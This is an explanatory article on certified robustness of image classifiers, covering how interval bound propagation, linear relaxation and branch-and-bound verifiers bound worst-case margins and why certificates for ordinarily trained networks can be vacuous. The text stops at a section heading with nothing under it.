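# Why certified robustness bounds for ordinarily trained networks can be vacuous, and how certified training addresses this

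## What a robustness certificate is and when it is vacuous

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that a classifier's answer cannot change when someone alters its input slightly. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that look unchanged to a person but that a neural network misclassifies because of small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. Researchers at first judged defences by running known attacks against them, but several defences failed against stronger attacks designed later. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives two examples, defensive distillation and an early form of adversarial training. A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every alteration up to a stated size, including those nobody has tried.

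It is often impossible in practice to prove that a network trained in the usual way is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports results for an ordinary classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in ten classes. The classifier misclassified 0.65% of the test images. Under an attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, the error rose to 27.72%, so the attack failed on more than 72% of the images. Yet within their time limits, the researchers could verify only a trivial bound for this network. A fragile network, a weak method of proof or both can produce such a result, and the bound alone is not enough to tell which.

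### Logits, margins and the perturbation set

A classifier for C classes takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes C scores, the logits. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Write z_k(x) for the logit of class k, y for the true class and j for a rival class. The margin against j is then

M_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x).

The answer is correct when all C − 1 margins are positive. If an image of an eight has a logit of 9.1 for "eight", 6.0 for "three" and less than 6.0 for every other digit, its smallest margin is 3.1.

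A large margin is not by itself evidence of robustness, because logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, points out that a standard network may have a much larger margin at an input than one of these networks and still lose it under a far smaller change to that input. Judging robustness requires knowing how far the margin can fall under the allowed input changes.

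The perturbation radius ε limits how much each coordinate of the input x may change. The perturbation set B(x, ε), called an ℓ∞ ball, contains every input x′ within that limit. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit may increase or decrease independently at the same time. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this set as a proxy for changes too small to notice, since "imperceptible" has no good formal definition.

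### Attacks and the two usual ways of training

An attack searches B(x, ε) for an input that the network gets wrong. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the set and repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true label. After each step, PGD moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value.

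PGD is good at finding adversarial examples, but it can miss them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at closely clustered losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. However, Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten restarts, at ε = 0.1, found nothing that changed the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found a permitted image that the same network classified as a two.

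Ordinary training picks the network's weights to minimise the average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, replaces each example's loss with the worst loss in its perturbation set:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of loss(x′, y) ].

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each training step attacks the current batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. This works well against attacks. The best MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest adversaries they tried. But PGD finds a high loss in the set, not necessarily the highest, so a low adversarial loss does not guarantee a low loss at the points PGD did not visit.

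### The certification problem

To certify an input, one has to find the worst margin over the whole perturbation set:

m(x, ε) = min over j ≠ y, and over x′ in B(x, ε), of M_j(x′).

If m(x, ε) is positive, no permitted change to the input makes the network's answer wrong. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in essentially this form, as minimising differences between logits.

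For a linear classifier the minimum has a formula. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w_i, plus a constant. The worst change moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, and, leaving aside the rule that pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the margin falls from M_j(x) to

M_j(x) − ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … ).

Suppose each of the 784 weights has size 0.05. At ε = 0.1, changing one pixel can lower the margin by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But if every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the margin, the total drop can reach 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, which exceeds the margin of 3.1 in the example of the eight.

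Deep networks have no such formula. Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at creases. De Palma and colleagues note that finding the exact worst case for such piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

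Researchers have answered this in two ways. One is to use an exact (or complete) verifier, which splits the problem into cases according to whether units are on or off, and discards whole groups of cases when it can show that they contain no counterexample. With enough time, it returns either a proof of robustness or an altered image that the network misclassifies. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, estimates that these verifiers can in practice handle networks of about 100,000 neurons if the networks were trained specifically to aid certification, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers if they were not.

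The other way is to quickly compute a number L(x, ε) that is provably no greater than m(x, ε). A method that guarantees this is called sound. If L is positive, m is too, and the input is certified. If L is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. For an input whose true worst margin is 0.4, a sound method might return 0.3, which proves robustness, or −2.1, which is also a valid lower bound but doesn't prove robustness.

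A sound bound can fall so far short because it minimises over too large a set. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that incomplete verifiers reason over an outer approximation of the exact set of outputs that the permitted inputs can produce. This approximation is a simpler shape that encloses the exact set, so it also contains combinations of logits that no permitted input produces. If one of these has a negative margin, the method cannot rule it out and must withhold the certificate. Interval bounds, which take the least computation, enclose the outputs of every layer in a box and so admit many such combinations. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey from a formal verification perspective, describes sound methods as preventing missed violations but tolerating false alarms.

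Even when the mathematics behind a certificate is correct, the software that computes it can be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents a bug in a published certifier that relied on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change. The bug let a maliciously prepared, non-robust MNIST network obtain a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, measured as straight-line distance across all pixels rather than per pixel. The researchers produced adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a different problem. Proofs usually concern a network computed at full numerical precision, but the deployed version rounds differently, and an adversary can exploit the difference.

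### Four accuracies in order

Over a test set these definitions give four numbers that always stand in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack, counting images it misclassified before the attack as errors. True robust accuracy is the share with m(x, ε) > 0, which no allowed attack can make the network misclassify. Certified accuracy is the share for which a sound method has proved m(x, ε) > 0. Only true robust accuracy is hard to obtain, but it is at least the certified accuracy and at most the attacked accuracy.

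Suppose a network classifies 98 of 100 test images correctly, PGD finds counterexamples for 8 of those 98, and a bounding method certifies none. The network is not robust on the 2 images it misclassified or the 8 with counterexamples. Each of the other 90 may be robust, with a proof that the method was too weak to find, or may have a counterexample that PGD missed. The true robust accuracy therefore lies somewhere between the certified accuracy of 0% and the accuracy under PGD of 90%, and these figures don't show where. If a better method certified 60 of the images, the range would shrink to between 60 and 90%.

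Tjeng and colleagues measured such brackets on real networks. One adversarially trained MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 99.04% and an accuracy of 95.90% under PGD attack at ε = 0.1. Their verifier found a few counterexamples that PGD had missed, which lowered the upper limit to 95.79%, and it certified 92.79%. It ran out of time on the remaining 3% of images. For a network whose training had included a bound, the verifier found a proof or a counterexample for every image, which gave a true robust accuracy of 95.62%. PGD had given an upper limit of 95.89% for this network, and an earlier, incomplete method had certified 94.18%.

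### When a certified accuracy is vacuous

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its output. No other kind of classifier is robust everywhere. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this by taking two inputs that get different answers and moving in a straight line from one to the other. The answer changes somewhere along the line, and at that point an arbitrarily small step is enough to change it. Certificates for any useful classifier therefore apply to particular inputs, and a robustness score has to count how many test inputs have one.

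A certified accuracy is vacuous when it is no higher than the accuracy of the best constant classifier on the same test set. A constant classifier assigns every image to the same class, so its accuracy is the same at every ε. The best one always picks the most common class, and its accuracy is that class's share of the test set, or 1/C when there are C equally common classes. This guarantee requires no training or proof, which makes it a natural baseline. Gowal and colleagues apply it to a version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the constant classifier has a verified error rate of 99.9%.

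A certified accuracy of 5% on ten classes is vacuous by this definition, since the constant classifier reaches 10%. The certificates behind the 5% are still valid proofs, and someone who cared about one of those images could rely on its certificate. The 5% also slightly narrows the range for the true robust accuracy. Only a certified accuracy of zero is logically empty. The definition is a standard of usefulness, and its threshold depends on the number of classes. On the 1,000-class ImageNet task, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% at ε = 1/255, about sixty times the constant classifier's accuracy, and rightly called it non-vacuous.

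A bound can certify nothing at ε = 0.1 and still certify most of the test set at ε = 0.01. The smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one, so the true worst-case margin cannot increase as ε grows. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) proves that the margin computed from interval bounds is also monotonic in ε, and continuous, for the usual feed-forward networks. At ε = 0 the intervals shrink to points and the computed margin equals the actual margin, so at some small enough radius even interval bounds certify every test image that the network classifies correctly with a positive margin. Any network that beats the constant classifier on clean images therefore has a radius at which its certified accuracy is not vacuous, though that radius may be far too small to matter. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls such networks "certifiable but useless" because their certificates are correct but have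 radii close to zero.

For every input, a verifier can prove that a constant classifier's prediction never changes, and the bound is exact. The result is still vacuous, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions and so is only 1/C. The share of provably stable predictions is therefore a poor measure unless it is reported with the share of correct ones. A vacuous result does not imply a loose bound, and a loose bound can still certify accuracy well above the baseline.

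The bounding method matters as much as the radius. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two small MNIST networks of the same architecture at ε = 0.1. They had trained one to do well on their own semidefinite bound, and other researchers had trained the second on a bound from linear programming. Converted from error rates, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the semidefinite bound | Certified by the linear bound |
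|---|---|---|---|
| On the semidefinite bound | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| On the linear bound | 78% | 7% | 74% |

Each network, with its weights unchanged, has a substantial guarantee under one method and a vacuous one under the other. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger jump. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, linear relaxations certified 1% of the test images and a semidefinite method certified 88%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same change of method at ε = 2/255 raised the share of images certified for a network from 6% to 40%. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the first figure in each pair that the network had no meaningful robustness.

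Tjeng and colleagues observe that an exact verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it resolves only some of its queries. On one network, their verifier reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on 372 images that the less computationally demanding bound of Raghunathan and colleagues had certified. Gowal and colleagues allowed an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a linear relaxation if it timed out, and counted the image as attackable if the relaxation also failed to certify it.

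Whether a certificate is vacuous therefore depends on the network, the radius, the bounding method and the time allowed. For the ordinary MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues, that sequence of solvers produced no guarantee at ε = 0.1 within those limits. A smaller radius, a tighter method or a longer run could produce a useful certificate for the same weights.

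## How interval bounds are computed and why they widen

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is among the simplest ways to compute a sound lower bound on the worst margin. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with a pair of limits and computes each layer's limits from the previous layer's. Gowal and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks. Even so, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

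### From the input box to the worst-case logits

One can describe an interval by its two endpoints, or by its centre μ and radius r, which is half its width. At the input, each pixel's interval is centred on the pixel's original value and has radius ε.

Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine, which means that they multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a vector of constants b. For these layers the centre and radius follow separate rules:

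μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer as an ordinary input would. For the radius, each unit can move by at most the sum of |w_j| r_j over its inputs, which is the worst-case sum for a linear classifier with r_j in place of ε. The constant b shifts the interval without widening it.

The interval then passes through the activation function, usually a ReLU. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The same rule works for any other increasing activation, such as the sigmoid. A ReLU leaves an interval wholly above zero unchanged and shrinks one wholly below zero to the single point 0. If the interval contains both negative and positive values, the ReLU is called unstable, and the output interval runs from 0 to u.

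A network with two inputs is enough to show the whole procedure. Let the inputs be x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, with ε = 0.1, and let the network have two hidden units and one margin:

a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂)

margin = a − b

Before its ReLU, unit a has centre 0.8 and radius (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3, so its interval is [0.5, 1.1], which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Unit b has centre −0.1 and radius (1 + 3) × 0.1 = 0.4, so its interval is [−0.5, 0.3], which the ReLU clips to [0, 0.3]. The smallest margin these intervals allow is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so the input is certified.

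For a classifier, IBP computes an interval for each logit. It then finds a lower bound on the margin between the true class and another class by subtracting the upper limit of the other class's logit from the lower limit of the true class's logit. Gowal and colleagues collect these limits into one vector of worst-case logits, using the lower limit for the true class and the upper limit for every other class. If the true class has the highest score in this vector, no permitted change to the input can change the prediction.

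### Merging the last layer with the margin

Bounding each logit first and subtracting afterwards wastes information, because all the logits depend on the same hidden units. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, with h₁ between 1 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1, and the logits are

z_y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 for the true class,

z_j = 2h₁ − h₂ for the rival.

Taken separately, z_y lies between 2.5 and 7.5 and z_j between 1 and 6, so the lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. But the unit h₁ raises both logits equally, so it cancels when they are subtracted. The margin is z_y − z_j = 2h₂ + 0.5, which can never be less than 0.5.

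Gowal and colleagues obtain the better bound by merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing that layer's interval bounds. If w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes, the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights w_y − w_j. Its radius is the sum of |w_y − w_j| r over the hidden units, whereas bounding the logits separately gives the sum of (|w_y| + |w_j|) r. The absolute value of a difference is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so merging never loosens the bound. In small networks trained on MNIST at ε = 0.4 with one choice of loss function, merging lowered the median verified error from 30.09% to 26.21%. For large networks, the corresponding figures were 18.32% and 18.03%.

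### What the bound costs

For each affine layer, IBP multiplies once by W for the centres and once by |W| for the radii, so it takes about as much computation as running the network forward twice, whatever the size of the input. Working with endpoints throughout would take four multiplications per layer, which may be why *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives a figure of four network evaluations. Bounds from linear relaxations take much more computation. According to the same paper, the number of evaluations needed to compute all the network's bounds that way grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

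### Lost dependence

In the two-input example, IBP gave a lower bound of 0.2, but the true worst margin is 0.5. IBP combines the lowest value of a, 0.5, with the highest value of b, 0.3. No single input produces both values, because a reaches 0.5 only when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, and b reaches 0.3 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1.

Each step of IBP computes exact bounds for the box that enters it. The error arises because IBP computes each neuron's bounds independently, so the final bounds generally do not correspond to any actual perturbation (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*).

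A margin with a single input x between −1 and 1 isolates the effect:

M(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

Here the two ReLUs are separate units that receive the same input, so their contributions always cancel and the true margin is 0.4 everywhere. IBP gives each unit the interval [0, 1], which makes the lower bound on the margin 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6. The margin could reach −0.6 only if x were at most 0 for one unit and equal to 1 for the other. Merging the last layer does not help, because the margin is already a single weighted sum of the two units, with weights 1 and −1. Methods that track the shared input close some or all of the gap between the bound and the true margin.

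The same function can also have other weights. Give both units an outgoing weight of size c:

M(x) = 0.4 + c · ReLU(x) − c · ReLU(x)

The margin is still 0.4 for every x, but IBP's lower bound is now 0.4 − c. This is exact when c = 0 and falls to −9.6 when c = 10. These networks all compute the same function, so they are equally robust, but IBP certifies only those with c below 0.4. The bound therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute.

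Ordinary training minimises a loss that depends only on the network's outputs. Every value of c produces the same outputs, so the loss does not favour the weights that IBP can certify. Many training recipes also include a separate penalty on large weights, which would favour a smaller c, but only as a side effect.

Interval bounds can widen even without a ReLU. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear expressions, 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Their sum is 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. Applying interval arithmetic to each expression and then to the sum gives −5 to 9, an interval seven times as wide.

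*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows where IBP loses precision in a network made only of affine layers. With two layers, W₁ followed by W₂, the true output radius is |W₂W₁| ε, whereas IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| ε. Terms of opposite sign can cancel in the product W₂W₁, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so every term adds to the width. The two results agree when the terms that contribute to each entry of the product all have the same sign, as they do when no weight is negative. Mao and colleagues also work through a small ReLU network whose true worst margin is 0.3 and for which IBP gives −0.6. The smallest box around the network's actual outputs would have certified it, so the failure came from computing a new box after every layer.

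### Growth from layer to layer

How much width this adds depends on the weights, and we can calculate it for random weights. Suppose each unit has n inputs and the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n. This is Kaiming initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks.

If every input to the layer has radius r, a unit's new radius is r times the sum of its n absolute weights. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π). With σ = √(2/n) this is 2/√(πn), and n such terms add up to an average of

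n × 2/√(πn) = 2√(n/π).

For n = 512, the radius grows by a factor of about 25.5. The sum has a standard deviation of only about 0.85 across units, so nearly every interval in the layer widens by a similar factor.

The ReLU then reduces this growth. It maps an interval from −r to r to one from 0 to r, halving its width. Intervals centred elsewhere also lose half their width on average if their centres are as likely to be negative as positive, because the ReLU removes as much width from an interval as it keeps from that interval's mirror image about zero. An affine layer followed by a ReLU therefore multiplies the radius by about √(n/π), or 12.8 for n = 512.

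Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, carried out this analysis for general random weights. They define the "difference gain" of a layer as the factor by which the average gap between upper and lower bounds grows, and show that it equals n/2 times the average absolute weight. A gain close to 1 would keep the bounds stable. Standard initialisations give much larger gains, as the appendix of *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reports for a seven-layer convolutional network, averaged over 100 random draws:

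| Initialisation | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming (Gaussian) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |

In a convolutional layer, n is the number of values under the filter, which is only 27 for a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image. The large gains come from later layers with many channels, and especially from the fully connected layers near the end. All three initialisations are designed to keep ordinary signals at a steady size, without regard to bounds. Shi and colleagues propose initial weights with a gain of exactly 1 for certified training.

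Over several layers the gains multiply. Take five layers, each with n = 512, Kaiming weights and a ReLU. Starting from a radius of ε at the input, the average IBP radius after each layer is roughly

13ε, 160ε, 2,100ε, 27,000ε, 340,000ε.

The assumption that the ReLUs halve the width becomes more accurate as the intervals grow. If the intervals in one layer have radius r before the ReLU, the centres in the next layer have a typical size of about 0.7r, compared with a radius of about 12.8r. Nearly all the intervals are then centred close to zero relative to their width, so nearly all the ReLUs are unstable.

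If a single perturbation changes every input by ε, up or down at random, each unit in the next layer changes by a sum of n terms with random signs, most of which cancel. The mean square of that sum is n × (2/n) × ε² = 2ε², so the typical change is √2 ε rather than 25.5ε. About half of the ReLUs are off and block the change, which halves the mean square and brings the typical change back to ε. This repeats in every layer, so after five layers the typical change is still about ε, while the IBP radius is about 340,000 times as large. To keep that radius below 1, ε must be below about 0.000003, roughly a thousandth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

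This comparison is not quite fair to IBP, because a certificate has to cover the worst perturbation, not just a typical one. After a single affine layer, IBP's interval for each unit is exact, so some perturbation does move a given unit by 25.5ε. Over several layers, IBP's bounds become loose if the true worst case grows more slowly than that. Krukowski and colleagues prove that this happens in networks made of random orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input and leave all distances unchanged. For k such layers, the smallest box around the true outputs has a radius of about √(2n/π) times the input radius, however large k is, while the IBP radius grows by about that factor raised to the power k. With n = 512 and five layers, the true worst case is about 18 times the input radius, and IBP's bound is about 1.9 million times the input radius.

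Krukowski and colleagues call this the wrapping effect, a term from the numerical study of dynamical systems. For example, if a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. IBP keeps this box and discards the rotated square. After eight such rotations, the original square is back where it started, at its original size, but IBP's box is 16 times as wide.

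### Ordinarily trained networks

These calculations describe networks before training. They assume that the weights are independent of one another and of the intervals they multiply, and are distributed symmetrically about zero. Training adjusts all the weights together to fit the same data, so these assumptions may no longer hold afterwards. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* notes in its appendix, when discussing networks with batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance), that a layer's outputs are no longer independent after a single training step. Training can also change the size of the weights and move intervals away from zero, in which case the ReLUs no longer remove half the width on average.

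The rule r′ = |W| r does not rely on any of these assumptions. In a trained network, the radius is still multiplied by the sum of a unit's absolute weights, which could be 5 or 50 and has to be measured. In principle, training could arrange the weights so that little cancellation is lost. Mao and colleagues found that training methods that use IBP tighten the bounds considerably, while other methods barely tighten them.

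Shi and colleagues tracked the bounds of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with a standard initialisation and batch normalisation throughout. They measured the first few epochs (passes through the training data) of certified training, when the training radius is still close to zero and the procedure is close to ordinary training. In the first epoch, the logarithm of the ratio between the average gap between the upper and lower bounds at the last layer and the same gap at the input was 16.29. It fell to 11.90 within the next few epochs. If these are natural logarithms, the bounds widened by a factor of about 12 million at first and nearly 150,000 later.

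Krukowski and colleagues measured output intervals for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some ordinarily and some with IBP. They converted the logits to class probabilities, computed the interval for each class and recorded the widest one. With IBP this width reached 1 even for perturbations that they describe as not very large. An interval of width 1 is vacuous because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

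Their experiment also shows how much of this width reflected the network's true output range. They estimated that range from below by running 1,000 random points from each input box through the network, and from above with affine arithmetic, a sound method that tracks linear relations between units. The true range must lie between the two estimates. For the medium and large MNIST networks, the estimates were close together, though slightly less so after ordinary training, and IBP's intervals were much wider than both. Most of the IBP width for those networks was therefore an artefact of the method. The test points were blends of two images, chosen to lie near the boundary between classes, where few inputs would be robust anyway. The experiment is good evidence about how tight the bounds are, but it doesn't measure certified accuracy.

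The closest measurement of certified accuracy from interval bounds alone comes from the ImageNet experiment of Gowal and colleagues, where an exact solver would have been too slow. At ε = 1/255, interval bounds gave only the trivial bound for the ordinarily trained network. That network's error under PGD was 100%, so a tighter method could not have certified more. Interval bounds also gave only the trivial bound for an adversarially trained network, even though it classified about 30% of the images correctly under the same attack.

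## Telling a fragile network from a loose bound

Gowal and colleagues obtained only the trivial bound for both of their ImageNet networks. PGD fooled the ordinarily trained network on every image, which showed that it was fragile. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on some images, and it may have been robust on some of those.

An image can go uncertified because an adversarial example exists within ε, because the image is robust but the bound is too loose to prove it, or because an exact verifier reached its time limit before finding a proof or a counterexample. When certified accuracy is zero, different images may have failed for different reasons. More computation on the same weights may be enough to resolve a loose bound or a timeout, but if the network is fragile, only changing it will help.

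### What attacks, bounds and longer runs can show

For a single image, the lowest margin an attack finds is an upper limit on the worst margin m(x, ε), because a permitted input produced it, and a sound bound is a lower limit. If the lowest margin PGD finds is 0.4 and a bounding method returns −0.1, the worst margin lies between −0.1 and 0.4, so the image may or may not be robust. A stronger attack may reduce the upper limit and a tighter bound may raise the lower one. The question is settled once both limits have the same sign.

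| Why the image is uncertified | Running an attack | Computing a tighter bound | Running an exact verifier for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adversarial example exists | Finds it or misses it | Can never certify the image | Eventually finds the example |
| The image is robust but the bound is loose | Finds nothing | Certifies the image if tight enough | Eventually proves robustness |
| The exact verifier ran out of time | Settles the image only by finding an adversarial example | Settles the image only by certifying it | Eventually gives one answer or the other |

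A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, especially at larger radii. Tjeng and colleagues used their exact verifier to count the images on which PGD missed an adversarial example. For a small convolutional MNIST network with certified training, PGD missed adversarial examples for only about 0.3% of the test images at ε = 0.1. For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found an error on 39.22% of the images, while the true figure was 48.98%. PGD was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away from the original image.

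A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but it does not show how common adversarial examples are within the perturbation set. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a random permitted input changes the network's answer. This probability is often so small that plain sampling would never find such an input, so the method works in stages. It draws random inputs, keeps a fixed share with the lowest margins, copies these, moves the copies at random without letting their margins rise above the cut-off, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If it falls below a preset threshold, the method stops and reports zero. The result is statistical and does not certify robustness, because an attacker needs only one adversarial example, however rare.

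### Linear relaxation

Interval bounds allow the output of an unstable ReLU to be anything from 0 to u, whatever its input. Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection between the two. If the input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,

y ≥ z,

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU runs along the two lower sides. Stable ReLUs are linear over their intervals, so they need no triangle. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle makes all the constraints linear, and a standard linear program can then find the lowest margin they allow.

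The toy margin M(x) = 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, is always 0.4, and IBP's lower bound for it is −0.6. Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the top side of each triangle is the line (x + 1)/2. The lowest margin comes from giving the first ReLU its smallest permitted value, which is the larger of 0 and x, and the second its largest, (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 these values are 0 and 0.5, and the bound is

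0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1.

This is much closer to the truth but still not a proof. The two triangles share the same x, but the relaxation doesn't require their outputs to be equal. If both outgoing weights have size c, the triangle bound is 0.4 − c/2, compared with 0.4 − c for IBP. The triangle relaxation therefore certifies the network for c up to 0.8 instead of 0.4, and fails for larger weights even though the network computes the same function for every c.

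Linear programs are slow at this scale. Each triangle needs limits l and u for its ReLU, and finding the best limits takes further linear programs, of which a practical network may need millions. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces the triangle with one straight line below the ReLU and one above it. As Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, describe it, the calculation then runs backwards from the output:

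1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, and so of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Repeat until only the pixels remain, then apply the formula for a linear classifier.

The upper line is the top of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that can be anything from 0 to 1, and the choice matters. For the toy margin the calculation gives

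0.4 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.1 + (α − 0.5)x,

whose minimum is −0.1 − |α − 0.5|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.6, no better than IBP, and a slope of 0.5 gives −0.1, as good as the full triangles. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It is one component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

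### Splitting into cases

Splitting the toy problem at x = 0 removes the error. When x ≥ 0 both ReLUs output x, and when x ≤ 0 both output 0. The margin is exactly 0.4 in each case, so the input is certified.

Branch and bound applies the same idea to whole networks. It first computes a bound using linear relaxation. If that bound is not positive, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the extra constraint may also make other ReLUs stable. A case with a positive bound needs no more splitting. The verifier splits the others again until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample.

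Tjeng and colleagues' verifier sets this up as a mixed integer program, where each unstable ReLU has a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Letting that variable take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem back into the triangle relaxation.

With k unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^k combinations of on and off, and an extension of the toy margin shows when a verifier would have to check them all. Suppose there are k separate inputs, each between −1 and 1 and each feeding its own pair of cancelling ReLUs. The margin is still a constant 0.4, but the triangle bound is 0.4 − 0.5k. Splitting on one input raises the bound by 0.5, so the bound becomes positive only after the verifier has split on all k inputs, which creates 2^k cases. For k = 50 that is about 1.1 × 10^15 cases, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second.

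The number of cases depends heavily on the margin. With k = 10 and a constant margin of 0.4, the verifier must check all 1,024 cases. With a margin of 4, the bound becomes positive once three of the ten inputs are split, so 8 cases are enough.

In the measurements of Tjeng and colleagues, the running time was related more closely to the number of unstable ReLUs than to the total number. These are averages per image for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

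| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

Even 55 unstable ReLUs allow about 3.6 × 10^16 combinations of on and off states, so the verifier must have ruled out nearly all of them in large groups. The last network has 120 times as many ReLUs as the first and took about 13 times as long to verify.

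The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the weights as well as on the function the network computes. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from ReluSplitter, a tool designed to make verification harder by rewriting a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same. A verifier can therefore time out because of how a network represents its function, even if the function is robust.

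### The convex relaxation barrier

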